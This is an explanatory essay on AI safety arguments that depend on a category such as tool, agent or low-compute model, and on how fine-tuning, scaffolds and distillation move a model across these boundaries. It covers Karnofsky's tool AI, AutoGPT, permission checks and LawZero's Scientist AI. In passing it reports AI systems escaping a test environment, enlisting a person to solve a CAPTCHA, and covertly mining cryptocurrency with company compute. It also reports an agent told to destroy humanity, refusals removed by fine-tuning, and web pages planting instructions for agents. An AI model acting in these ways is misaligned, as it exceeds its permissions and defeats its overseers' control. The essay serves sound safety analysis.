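# Safety Proposals That Depend on a Category of AI: Which Boundaries Held When Models Were Wrapped, Fine-Tuned or Distilled

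## How a safety argument comes to depend on a category

Proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) often sort systems into categories and treat one category as safe enough to build or release. Some separate tools, which answer questions, from agents, which act. Others separate narrow systems from general ones, or models trained with little computation from those trained with a great deal. This approach is appealing because a developer or a government can check a system's category without predicting everything it might do. But it protects people only while the system stays in the category judged safe enough, and users and other companies often modify AI models, in many cases cheaply.

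### How developers make a model and how people use it

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them a little each time the model makes a mistake. The first and usually largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, images or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers measure this computation, or "compute", in FLOP; one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

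Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Fine-tuning trains it further on new data or rewards, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. The developer may supply examples from one field, such as a large set of radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desired outputs and penalises the rest. The rewards can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again, not only the original developer.

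Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Distillation can spread the best existing model's abilities even when that model's weights are secret, but because it needs a teacher, it cannot by itself surpass that model.

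Inference is the use of a trained model, and inference compute is the computation used to produce its answers. "Reasoning" models, which appeared in late 2024, use more inference compute because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. To do more, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and acts on its outputs. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built from several models, a chat interface and web access. A scaffold can also turn a model into an agent, which chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal without a person approving each one.

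Some companies keep their weights closed and only let outsiders send requests to the model. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change.

### The third premise

The usual argument from a category to safety has three premises:

1. Systems of kind C lack a certain danger.
2. This system is of kind C.
3. This system will stay of kind C.

Suppose C is the class of models that cannot find security flaws in software. The first premise is then a claim about what attackers need, and tests can support the second. The third, which usually goes unstated, is a prediction about what other people will do with the model after its release. This is the premise that scaffolding and fine-tuning can undermine. A better scaffold can make it false even though the tests were accurate for the system as it stood.

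The premise is easiest to see in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) observed that AI developers were relying largely on "implicit or explicit inability arguments", which hold that a system could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched an early case in the same form for a system of that time, with a list of capability red lines and evidence that the system did not cross them.

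One can defend the third premise by promising that nobody will change the system in the relevant way, or by arguing that no change would matter. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In its control argument, the system could cause serious harm, but restrictions prevent it. The argument includes the claims that the system "will not be modified such that it can use its capabilities" for harm and that nobody will steal the weights. In its intrinsic argument, the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Oddly, the support for this second argument includes training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Further training may remove those refusals, so only a real lack of ability could support the word "regardless".

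*Safety Cases* (2024) sets a stricter standard for inability. A red team first lists the ways users or the AI could cause harm if the system were unrestricted. The team then designs proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies. The system must fail the tasks even after being fine-tuned to do them, and the developer must show that fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the system has. This tests the third premise by experiment, because the testers themselves try to push the system out of its category.

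The test result is only as good as the testers' effort, which Goemans and colleagues say can fall short in several ways. A skilled attacker could do more by building an agent around the model than by chatting with it. Others may keep better methods secret, and a state may have a private database of software vulnerabilities that makes better fine-tuning data than any the testers had. If the weights are open, the developer cannot withdraw the model when one of these things happens.

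Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that most safety arguments were conditional claims supported by test results. At most a tenth of the studies tied those claims to monitoring after deployment.

### Crossing cost

Moving a system from the safe side of a boundary to the other side takes compute, data, skill and time. The amount means little unless it is compared with the resources needed to build the dangerous system from scratch. If the two are equal, releasing the safe system doesn't make the dangerous one easier to obtain, since anyone able to convert it could have built the dangerous one anyway. If conversion takes a thousandth as much, the release puts the dangerous system within reach of everyone who has a thousandth of the resources needed to build it.

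Modifying an AI model can cost far less than developing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the compute for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $50 million. They found that the fine-tuning behind many improvements took less than 1% of a model's pre-training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model that cost as much as GPT-4, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000.

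Compute can understate the work needed to move a model across a category boundary, though. In one case Davidson and colleagues describe, fine-tuning took about 0.001% of the pre-training compute, but people first had to label 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning. At five seconds a label, that is more than 1,100 hours of labeling.

A boundary's usefulness also depends on who can see a crossing. A company that serves a closed model can inspect requests and cut off a user, but nobody watches what a person does with downloaded weights on a private machine. A government that tracked large stocks of chips might notice a frontier training run but would miss a small fine-tuning run. It also matters whether the rule covers the converted system. A legal threshold in training compute, for example, may bind the firm that trained the original model but not the firm that later added the scaffold. A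 boundary that is easy to cross can still do some good if the authorities can see the crossing and the rule still applies to the converted system.

### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to measure how much a modification improves a model, because a ten-point rise on a mathematics test and a ten-point rise on a reading test are not the same amount of progress. Davidson and colleagues converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They measured the score of a modified model that had been trained with compute C, then estimated the compute C′ that an unmodified model of the same family would have needed to reach that score. The gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the modification raised the score as much as using five times the training compute would have.

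One of their examples uses two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion and about 6.7 billion parameters (the paper rounds the second to 6). Researchers fine-tuned both models on 7,500 math word problems. They also trained a copy of the smaller one as a "verifier", which estimates whether a proposed solution is correct. The small model outscored the large one when it wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one that the verifier rated highest.

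Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads. Both models read 300 billion tokens in pre-training, which gives:

- small model: 6 × 6.7 billion × 300 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP
- large model: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The large model took 26 times as much compute to train as the small one. Since the small model with the verifier did better than the large one, the verifier's gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. The verifier learned from 7,500 × 100 solutions of about 200 tokens each. That is 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the pre-training data, and training on them took about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Someone who already had the small model could therefore overtake the large one on this test with about a fifty-thousandth of the large one's training compute.

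The remaining compute is used each time the system answers a question. Writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times the compute of a single answer from the small model. If the compute per answer grows in proportion to model size, that is nearly eight times what the large model needs for one answer. The extra compute would be significant for a company with millions of users but negligible for a person with one important question.

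The estimates for other techniques, all from 2023 or earlier, varied widely:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training, as share of pre-training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: calculator, search engine and others (Toolformer) | none to over 20, by task | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Tools: web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Prompting: worked examples of step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
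| Scaffold: agent that tries, tests and revises (LATS) | over 10 in programming | none | about 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations (Orca) | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from published papers, whose authors had some reason to choose flattering tests. Toolformer and the GPT-3 model it beat came from different families, so part of that gain may not come from tools. Gains also change with model size, so a multiplier measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method at compute C.

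A more awkward problem for measuring crossings is that the gain is meaningful only where more pre-training would eventually have produced the same result. No bare language model, however large, can browse the web or run code, so most agent scaffolds have no gain to report. LATS has one because bare models could also take its programming test. The gain therefore cannot measure most of the change from a tool to an agent, where a boundary is most likely to lie.

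Later estimates are similar in size. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's first reasoning models with GPT-4o, their likely predecessor, and found a gain of around 10 on science and mathematics tests, most likely for less than 20% more training compute. About a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement. However, fine-tuning is no longer a tiny share of the budget at the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that GPT-5's total was smaller because OpenAI had turned to scaling up post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An outsider can still do a small amount of fine-tuning cheaply.

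A developer who cannot prevent modifications to a model can set a safety margin to allow for them. Davidson and colleagues recommended testing a model with the best enhancements available, treating the result as a lower bound on its capabilities, and applying protective measures well before the model reached a worrying level. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a margin by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten. Nobody knew how large the margin had to be. Davidson and colleagues suspected that gains shrink as techniques are combined, but they had too little data to confirm this or to tell whether the gains had a ceiling.

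### Gains from outside the model

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, raises the same worry about regulation. It argues that much of AI governance is based on the assumption that a model's abilities depend mainly on the compute and data used to train it, and so concentrates on testing the model before release. The paper divides the improvements this approach misses into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

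Inference gain comes from spending more compute on each answer. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a technique for combining many attempts. Crossing a boundary this way costs mostly money, which the user has to spend again on every question.

Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Most products built on AI models add nothing to what the best systems can do, but a few add a lot, including Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown software flaw. The main requirement is expertise, and the first developers have to supply much of it, because others can freely copy a scaffold once its design is public.

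Asset gain comes from giving a model something that its developers and testers never had, such as classified data, government expertise or special hardware. Only the few who hold the asset can cross a boundary this way, and it may cost them very little. The size of the gain is uncertain. Goemans and colleagues cite the 2023 survey for the claim that specialised data sets can be worth a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute. The survey's nearest figure for fine-tuning alone is a 1,700-fold gain on a mathematics test. That figure comes from a fitted trend line, and Davidson and colleagues thought that some of the method's results were implausibly high. Their direct comparison of models supports a gain of more than 67-fold.

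Goemans and colleagues think governance of the model itself should be "complemented rather than replaced". They concede that a base model's abilities still limit what a scaffold or extra inference can achieve, and that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Controlling the strongest models therefore still limits what scaffolds can do. But they argue that as widely available models improve, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if only a few people or organizations still control the most capable systems.

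They also describe a change in how developers test models. Evaluators increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of asking what the model can do. The test therefore covers the resources and time needed to cross a category boundary, although they doubt that any developer could anticipate everything users will draw out.

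## Tool AI and the program loop that makes it an agent

Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It expected an AGI to be an agent pursuing a fixed goal, and it hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly" goals that such an agent could pursue without disaster. Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. His critics doubted that a very capable tool would be safe or that people would keep it a tool.

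### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Google Maps plans routes better than a person does, but nothing in it depends on which road the user takes, so tricking the user would serve no purpose.

He defined the two kinds of system by two steps each:

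- A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity P, using a fixed set of data. It then explains the result to the user, including the action's likely effects and the best alternatives.
- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

Since a tool and an agent do the same calculation, Karnofsky argued that a programmer who could separate the calculation from the step that follows could choose what that step would be. Nearly all existing software allowed this. IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily list its candidate answers with a score for each. He concluded that the tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre later used "tool AI" more loosely, for AI that stays under human control.

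The case for tools is that they need not be perfectly safe to be safer than agents. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from a Friendly agent above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory behind it, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. With a tool, people can read the answer, notice a mistake and ask again. They can also examine what a proposed goal would lead to before any machine acts on it.

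Karnofsky also responded to the objection that developers would build agents in a race for power. He wrote that developers that reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the Singularity Institute, but it means conceding that tools will be turned into agents unless someone enforces the boundary.

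Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, describes one way for a tool to cross into being an agent that he approved of. A tool that needed more data would at first only propose ways to collect it. Over time, programmers could let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. A system administrator who commented on the post recognised the pattern from work. He would write a program that answered a question, and when it did so reliably, he would give it the power to act with as little human input as possible.

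### Would a very capable tool be safe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied that much of the difficulty was hidden in explaining a result to the user. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why a pawn should move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A program explaining a plan that complex has to choose what to say, so it needs some measure of a good explanation. If that measure is how happy the user is, the program can score well by giving false comfort. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Yudkowsky did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer, but he thought designing one correctly would not be much easier than designing an agent correctly.

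Armstrong (2012) developed the same worry in *Tools versus agents*. A superintelligent tool's plan would probably be a list of obscure instructions: run this algorithm, fund that laboratory, send this email to a politician. People would therefore have to choose between plans by reading summaries. If the tool rated a summary by whether people would later agree with it, the best-rated plan might be one that changed what people agreed with. Armstrong did see an advantage in people carrying out a tool's plan themselves, because they could stop halfway if they disliked where it was going. However, a tool that took this into account would favour plans that nobody would want to stop until it was too late. He judged tools slightly safer than agents.

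How far this objection reaches depends on what exactly the program maximises. Let a be a plan and m a message to the user. A program could choose in either of these ways:

- choose the plan a that maximises E[P | people carry out a]
- choose the message m that maximises E[P | people read m]

Here E[P | …] is the expected value of P under the stated condition. Only the second rule rewards a program for persuading the reader. *Superintelligence 16* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group, illustrates this with a program that looks for ways to make paperclips. Under the first rule, a plan that would make a huge number of paperclips but sounds too awful to carry out still outranks an attractive plan that would make fewer. The user might overlook a harmful detail in a plan, but the program did not choose the plan because it hid that detail.

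Karnofsky's definition describes the first rule, so he had a good answer to the charge of manipulation. That answer applies less well to modern chat models trained on human ratings of their responses, because developers reward these models for their messages' effect on a reader, which is closer to the second rule.

Grace's group was reading *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AI into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle only answers questions, although it may be an agent whose goal is to answer them. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues broad goals without waiting for commands. As Grace (2014) records in *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom thought that anyone able to build a good oracle could probably build a generally capable AI, so he expected the step from one to the other to take little extra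 work.

Bostrom objected that a powerful tool would have to search through many possible solutions, and might find one that met the user's stated criterion by means the user had never considered. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* describes a harmless case that Bostrom mentions in his book. The researchers Bird and Layzell used evolutionary software to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. They expected an oscillator, but the software found a circuit that worked as a radio, using the circuit board's tracks as an antenna to pick up a faint signal from nearby machines and amplifying it.

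Bostrom worried that a stronger search process might also plan how to search, including how to acquire resources or remove obstacles. He wrote that if powerful search could produce such behaviour by accident, it might be better to create agents on purpose.

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that a specialised system can't become a general agent spontaneously, however intelligent it gets. The paper separates beliefs, which describe the world, from desires, which direct action. It argues that learning can improve a system's beliefs, but new desires have to come from existing ones or from an outside influence. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's board game program, is better at chess than any human, yet it only arranges pieces on a board. If it had the broader desire to win chess matches, it would try to talk people into playing. The paper accepts that a programmer could supply broader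 desires from outside, which is how people later turned language models into agents.

### Two arguments that people would prefer agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes the economic argument that people who remove the human step will outcompete people who keep it. Suppose an AI takes 60 seconds to propose an action and a person takes 20 seconds to approve it, or 80 seconds in total. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the total falls to 26 seconds, and the person accounts for more than three-quarters of it. Even an infinitely fast AI could make the process only four times faster. As the AI improves, the person causes a larger share of the delay, so the reward for removing the person grows.

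Human judgement can also lose its value. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Yudkowsky had made the related point that the software people notice is the kind that displays suggestions, as in Karnofsky's examples. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and a trading program that waited for approval would miss the trade. Commenters on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a thread about the proposal, added that a tool AGI and an agent AGI would use the same technology, and that demand for agents already existed.

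Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. The pressure to adopt them also differs between jobs. It is strong where delays are harmful and mistakes are not serious, as with sorting email, and weaker where a mistake could kill someone. Plenty of software, including most spreadsheets, still runs only on a user's command.

The technical argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, whatever the market prefers. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside sources to consult should learn faster than one that accepts whatever people give it. Gwern's short proof is that an agent can always decline to act, so it can use every strategy open to a tool, as well as others. The best result available to an agent is therefore at least as good as the best available to a tool.

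The proof concerns the best possible strategy, which training may not find. Gwern notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The argument also uses "action" very broadly, and Gwern's examples include a network attending to one part of an image, a training program picking its next example, and a system running experiments in the world. Only the last needs the power to act outside the computer. A developer could accept most of the technical argument and still require a person to approve every purchase and email.

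Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, described how a tool could become an agent even without competition or faster learning. Someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources at hand. The tool is one of those resources and may be uniquely good at the job, so the best plan is often to let the tool carry it out.

### Deleting the line that asks a person

Converting a question-answering model into an agent takes very little code. Suppose a folder holds twelve files of rainfall readings, one for each month, and someone wants the name of the wettest month written into a new file. The model can only reply with text. The following program, simplified from working Python, does the rest:

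```
1  history = [task]
2  while True:
3      step = ask_model(history)
4      if step == "done": break
5      if input(step + "  Run this? ") != "yes": break
6      result = run(step)
7      history = history + [step, result]
```

Line 3 sends the model everything that has happened so far and asks for the next command. Line 5 shows the command to a person, line 6 runs it, and line 7 adds the outcome to the history. A run might go like this:

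1. The model replies with a command that lists the files. The program runs it and records the twelve names.
2. The model replies with a command that adds up each file. The October file has commas where the others have decimal points, so the command fails, and the program records the error message.
3. The model replies with a corrected command, and the program records twelve totals. November is the highest.
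4. The model replies with a command that writes "November" into a new file.
5. The model replies "done", and the loop ends.

The model's weights don't change while the program runs. In each call, the model only answers a question about what to do next, so every call fits Karnofsky's description of a tool. With line 5 in place, a person approves all four commands. Deleting that line is enough to make the program as a whole an agent, because the commands then run without anyone's approval.

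Running the agent costs more than asking a single question, because the model processes the history again at every step. If each step adds k tokens, the model processes about k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps. At 200 tokens a step, that is 3,000 tokens for five steps but about a million for 100. Software can store the results of some of this work between calls, which lowers the bill.

### AutoGPT and the first rush to build agents

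Karnofsky's default picture looked right for about a decade. The first widely used language models wrote text when people asked for it and otherwise did nothing. Then, in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that ran an elaborate version of the loop above. The user typed a goal, and at each step AutoGPT prompted the model for "thoughts", a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command, such as a web search or an instruction to write a file. By default it waited for approval before running each command, but in "continuous" mode it ran them without approval.

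Many people tried AutoGPT and similar projects within weeks of their release. An anonymous user started a copy of AutoGPT with instructions to destroy humanity. It looked up weapons and posted on Twitter, and nothing came of it. The episode still counts against any safety argument that assumes everyone will use a tool as intended, because someone deliberately did otherwise almost as soon as it was easy.

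AutoGPT was a poor agent. It repeated searches, lost track of its goal and divided simple jobs into more and more subtasks. The standard version of GPT-4 could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so the scaffold had to shorten or discard earlier steps. GPT-4's developers had also trained it to give good single answers, with little practice at recovering from a mistake several steps into a job.

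Small error rates matter a great deal in a long task. If a system gets each step right with probability p and cannot recover from an error, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ:

| Chance that each step succeeds | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |

A better scaffold could help by checking results and retrying, but the checks often relied on the same model that had made the mistake.

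In an April 2023 forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one participant credited Karnofsky with anticipating the boom in generative models but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because people were turning those models into agents as fast as they could. AutoGPT's failures didn't count against this, since they showed that the loop could turn a tool into an agent before the model had the skills to be an effective one.

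### Planning moves into the weights

Developers then trained those skills into the models. In reinforcement learning on long tasks, the model works inside a loop much like the one above, for instance on a faulty program, and gets a reward if the program passes its tests at the end. A simple method called REINFORCE changes the weights θ in the direction

R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where R is the reward for the whole run and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the model chooses step aₜ after history hₜ. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that probability fastest. If R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, every step of a successful run becomes more likely. That includes rereading an error message or trying another approach after the first one fails. Nobody has to write these habits into the scaffold.

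Training is a second way to turn a tool into an agent, and it changes the model itself. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites two OpenAI models: o1, which escaped from its test environment to repair a broken test, and GPT-4, which planned to have a person solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The o1 case fits the argument well, since training on difficult problems rewards this kind of persistence. The CAPTCHA case is less clear, because GPT-4 predates most training on long tasks and some of its planning may have come from imitating human writing. Gwern had already noticed that GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after learning only to predict text.

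As models improved, elaborate scaffolds became less important for ordinary software work. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that one programming scaffold improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than tenfold would. In early 2026, the evaluation organisation METR compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that the commercial scaffolds did not clearly do better on its software tasks.

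METR compared working scaffolds with each other, so its results don't show that a model can do without one. Without a loop, the model could not run any commands. Specialised scaffolds may still add a lot, as Google DeepMind's Big Sleep did in the search for software flaws.

The shift has disappointed some people's hope, around 2023, that scaffolds would make an AI system's agency open to inspection. A language model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't work out a long plan all at once. In a scaffold like AutoGPT, intermediate results pass from one call to the next as text. A designer could have one call propose steps and another criticise them, and people could read everything that passed between them. People could therefore inspect the system's agency if it came from this arrangement, whereas agency that came from fine-tuning would be hidden in billions of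 numbers. The goal could also be written in plain language, and one participant in the 2023 discussion thought that, with some caveats, getting such a system to do what its user intended was about as hard as stating the intention.

Nobody has shown that this view of safety was wrong. An agent that planned entirely in readable text, between calls to a model with no training in long tasks, might well be easier to supervise. But such agents performed badly, and developers found that training models on long tasks worked better. This fits what the computer scientist Richard Sutton had called the "bitter lesson" of AI research, which is that general methods that use more computation tend to overtake structures people design by hand.

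A supervisor can still read the commands an agent issued, the results it received, and often some written reasoning. But the supervisor can't tell from the seven-line program whether the agent will stop after a failed command or look for a workaround, because that now depends on the model's weights.

Training has also made the first conversion more consequential. Deleting the approval line produced an unreliable agent in 2023 but now produces a competent one, because the developer has already done the expensive training. *LLMs as a planning overhang* had warned of something similar, arguing that language models used as planning tools would not threaten humanity directly but would speed things up once agents arrived. Since people would build agents anyway, the essay suggested that it might be better to slow down the planning tools and speed up research on agents, so that influential agents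 appeared before the tools were too powerful. This would be risky because it would hasten the systems it is meant to make safer. But the warning explains why a good question-answering model can be dangerous even if its developer never adds a loop.

### Permissions outside the model

However well a model plans, it cannot send an email unless some program sends it. That program can check each action first. Line 5 does not have to be all or nothing, either:

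```
5      if step not in allowed and input(step + "  Run this? ") != "yes": break
```

With this change, the program immediately runs commands on an approved list and shows all others to a person. The list might include reading files but not deleting them. Telling the model in the prompt to ask first is weaker, since the model may misread or ignore the instruction, but it cannot skip line 5, the line that runs its commands.

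Coding agents work similarly. By default, Claude Code asks before it changes a file or runs most commands. Users can approve kinds of commands in advance or turn the questions off, and the agent then works through a long series of edits and tests without asking before each step. Other limits can still apply when nobody is watching. For example, the agent's account may have no access to payments, or the agent may run on an isolated machine that holds no private data.

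These limits matter more as agents read material from strangers. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) expected the internet to become an ecology of scrapers, humans and AI agents, where some people would plant things to make it less hospitable for others. Line 7 of the program above adds the last command's output to the history, which the model then reads, so instructions meant for the agent can reach it through a web page. If the model follows them, an outside check can still block the harmful command.

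However, the check offers little protection if its list includes a command that runs any program, because the agent can then do almost anything by writing a program first. Gwern also expected users to check a tool's answers less as they came to trust it, and an approval step loses much of its value when the person has already approved a hundred requests in a row.

The check also binds only the person who runs it. Customers who send requests to a closed model and people who have downloaded an open-weight model can both write a different loop. A company can make its own product ask for approval before spending money, but it can't do this for every program that other people build on the same model.

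## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no goals

Karnofsky classed an AI as a tool if a person reads its answer before anyone acts on it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, bases his category on how developers train the system. His non-profit organisation, LawZero, is working on a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. Other people could still build an agent around it, and LawZero hopes they will use it inside agents as a check on dangerous actions. The training is meant to ensure that any goals in the combined system come from people, or from code that people can read, rather than from the predictor.

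### Goals that nobody wrote

LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit from implicit agency. Agency is explicit when anyone with the code can find its source, such as a loop that prompts a model until a task is done. It is implicit when training gives a model drives that nobody designed. LawZero attributes implicit agency to both main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate text by people who wanted things, including to stay alive. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for what its outputs achieve.

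In one of LawZero's examples, researchers at the technology company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an AI agent had opened a connection from the company's network to an outside address and used company chips to mine cryptocurrency. The developers clearly had not intended this, but the incident doesn't show which part of the agent's training caused it, so LawZero's diagnosis is plausible but still a hypothesis. LawZero acknowledges that researchers who study such behaviour often detect it without finding the cause.

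Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to the agents that leading companies were building. They based agency on three properties, each a matter of degree:

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
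- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal.
- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire and use knowledge.

The argument for Scientist AI is that an AI needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goals to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have very few affordances and no goals. Restricting both is a precaution, since a system can have each property to some degree.

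In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) illustrate goal-directedness with two programs. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to predict labels accurately has no such preference, although it gains one if its trainer gives one label twice the weight of the other. They group a language model that has only learned to predict text with the classifier, but add that scaffolding or further training can easily give it goals.

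The idea of an oracle that only answers questions is much older. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed how to control and use one in 2012, and much of the early work looked for ways to contain a superintelligence once it existed. LawZero instead wants to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences. Containment alone would not be enough, because people act on an oracle's answers, and an oracle trained to maximize long-term accuracy might learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict.

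### From raw text to a guarded answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in mathematical detail, beginning with the data. An ordinary language model learns to predict the sentence "The Earth is flat" wherever it appears. Scientist AI's dataset would instead record that a particular source made this claim on a particular date, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements would appear as plain facts. If someone flooded the internet with flat-Earth text, an ordinary model would become more likely to repeat it, whereas Scientist AI should mainly learn more about the people who wrote it. Likewise, a sentence announcing a plan to destroy the world would be evidence about its writer rather than an example to imitate.

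The next step is to train a neural network, the predictor, on these records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would hold after seeing the data. Such a reasoner starts with a prior probability for every possible explanation of the world, with simpler explanations getting more, and updates it by the rule

P(explanation | data) ∝ P(explanation) × P(data | explanation)

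The reasoner finds the probability of a statement by averaging over all the explanations. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the predictor learns to approximate it. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true.

A predictor trained on records of what people said might learn only what people say. To prevent this, a second component, the Explainer, proposes possible causes for each record. If the record is "a doctor wrote that this mushroom is poisonous", one proposed cause must be that the mushroom really is poisonous, and the predictor has to estimate how likely that is. The same fact would explain a laboratory measurement and a warning in another language. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn facts rather than just imitate people, because one fact can explain so many records. They treat this as an assumption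 that would need testing in a working system.

The prior also assigns lower probability to explanations with a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues noted in the 2025 proposal that adding ten bits of secret instructions to an explanation would cut its prior probability by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and that an elaborate agenda would need many more bits.

### Training that ignores consequences

The third part of the design, consequence-invariant training, separates the predictor from most chatbots and agents. Under LawZero's rule, training must never reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers cause once people use them. The rule applies to the training objective, each weight update and the choice between saved versions of the network. The predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including its own answers. Events after its release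 can be added to a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as further records to explain.

Bengio and colleagues define the property with a symmetry. Let σ be a rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past, and all the prior probabilities, as they were. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every such σ. In other words, swapping two futures that were equally likely to begin with should swap the predictor's answers and do nothing else. A perfect Bayesian reasoner has this property. A half-trained network will not, so the requirement falls on the training process, which must not favour a predictor over its mirror image.

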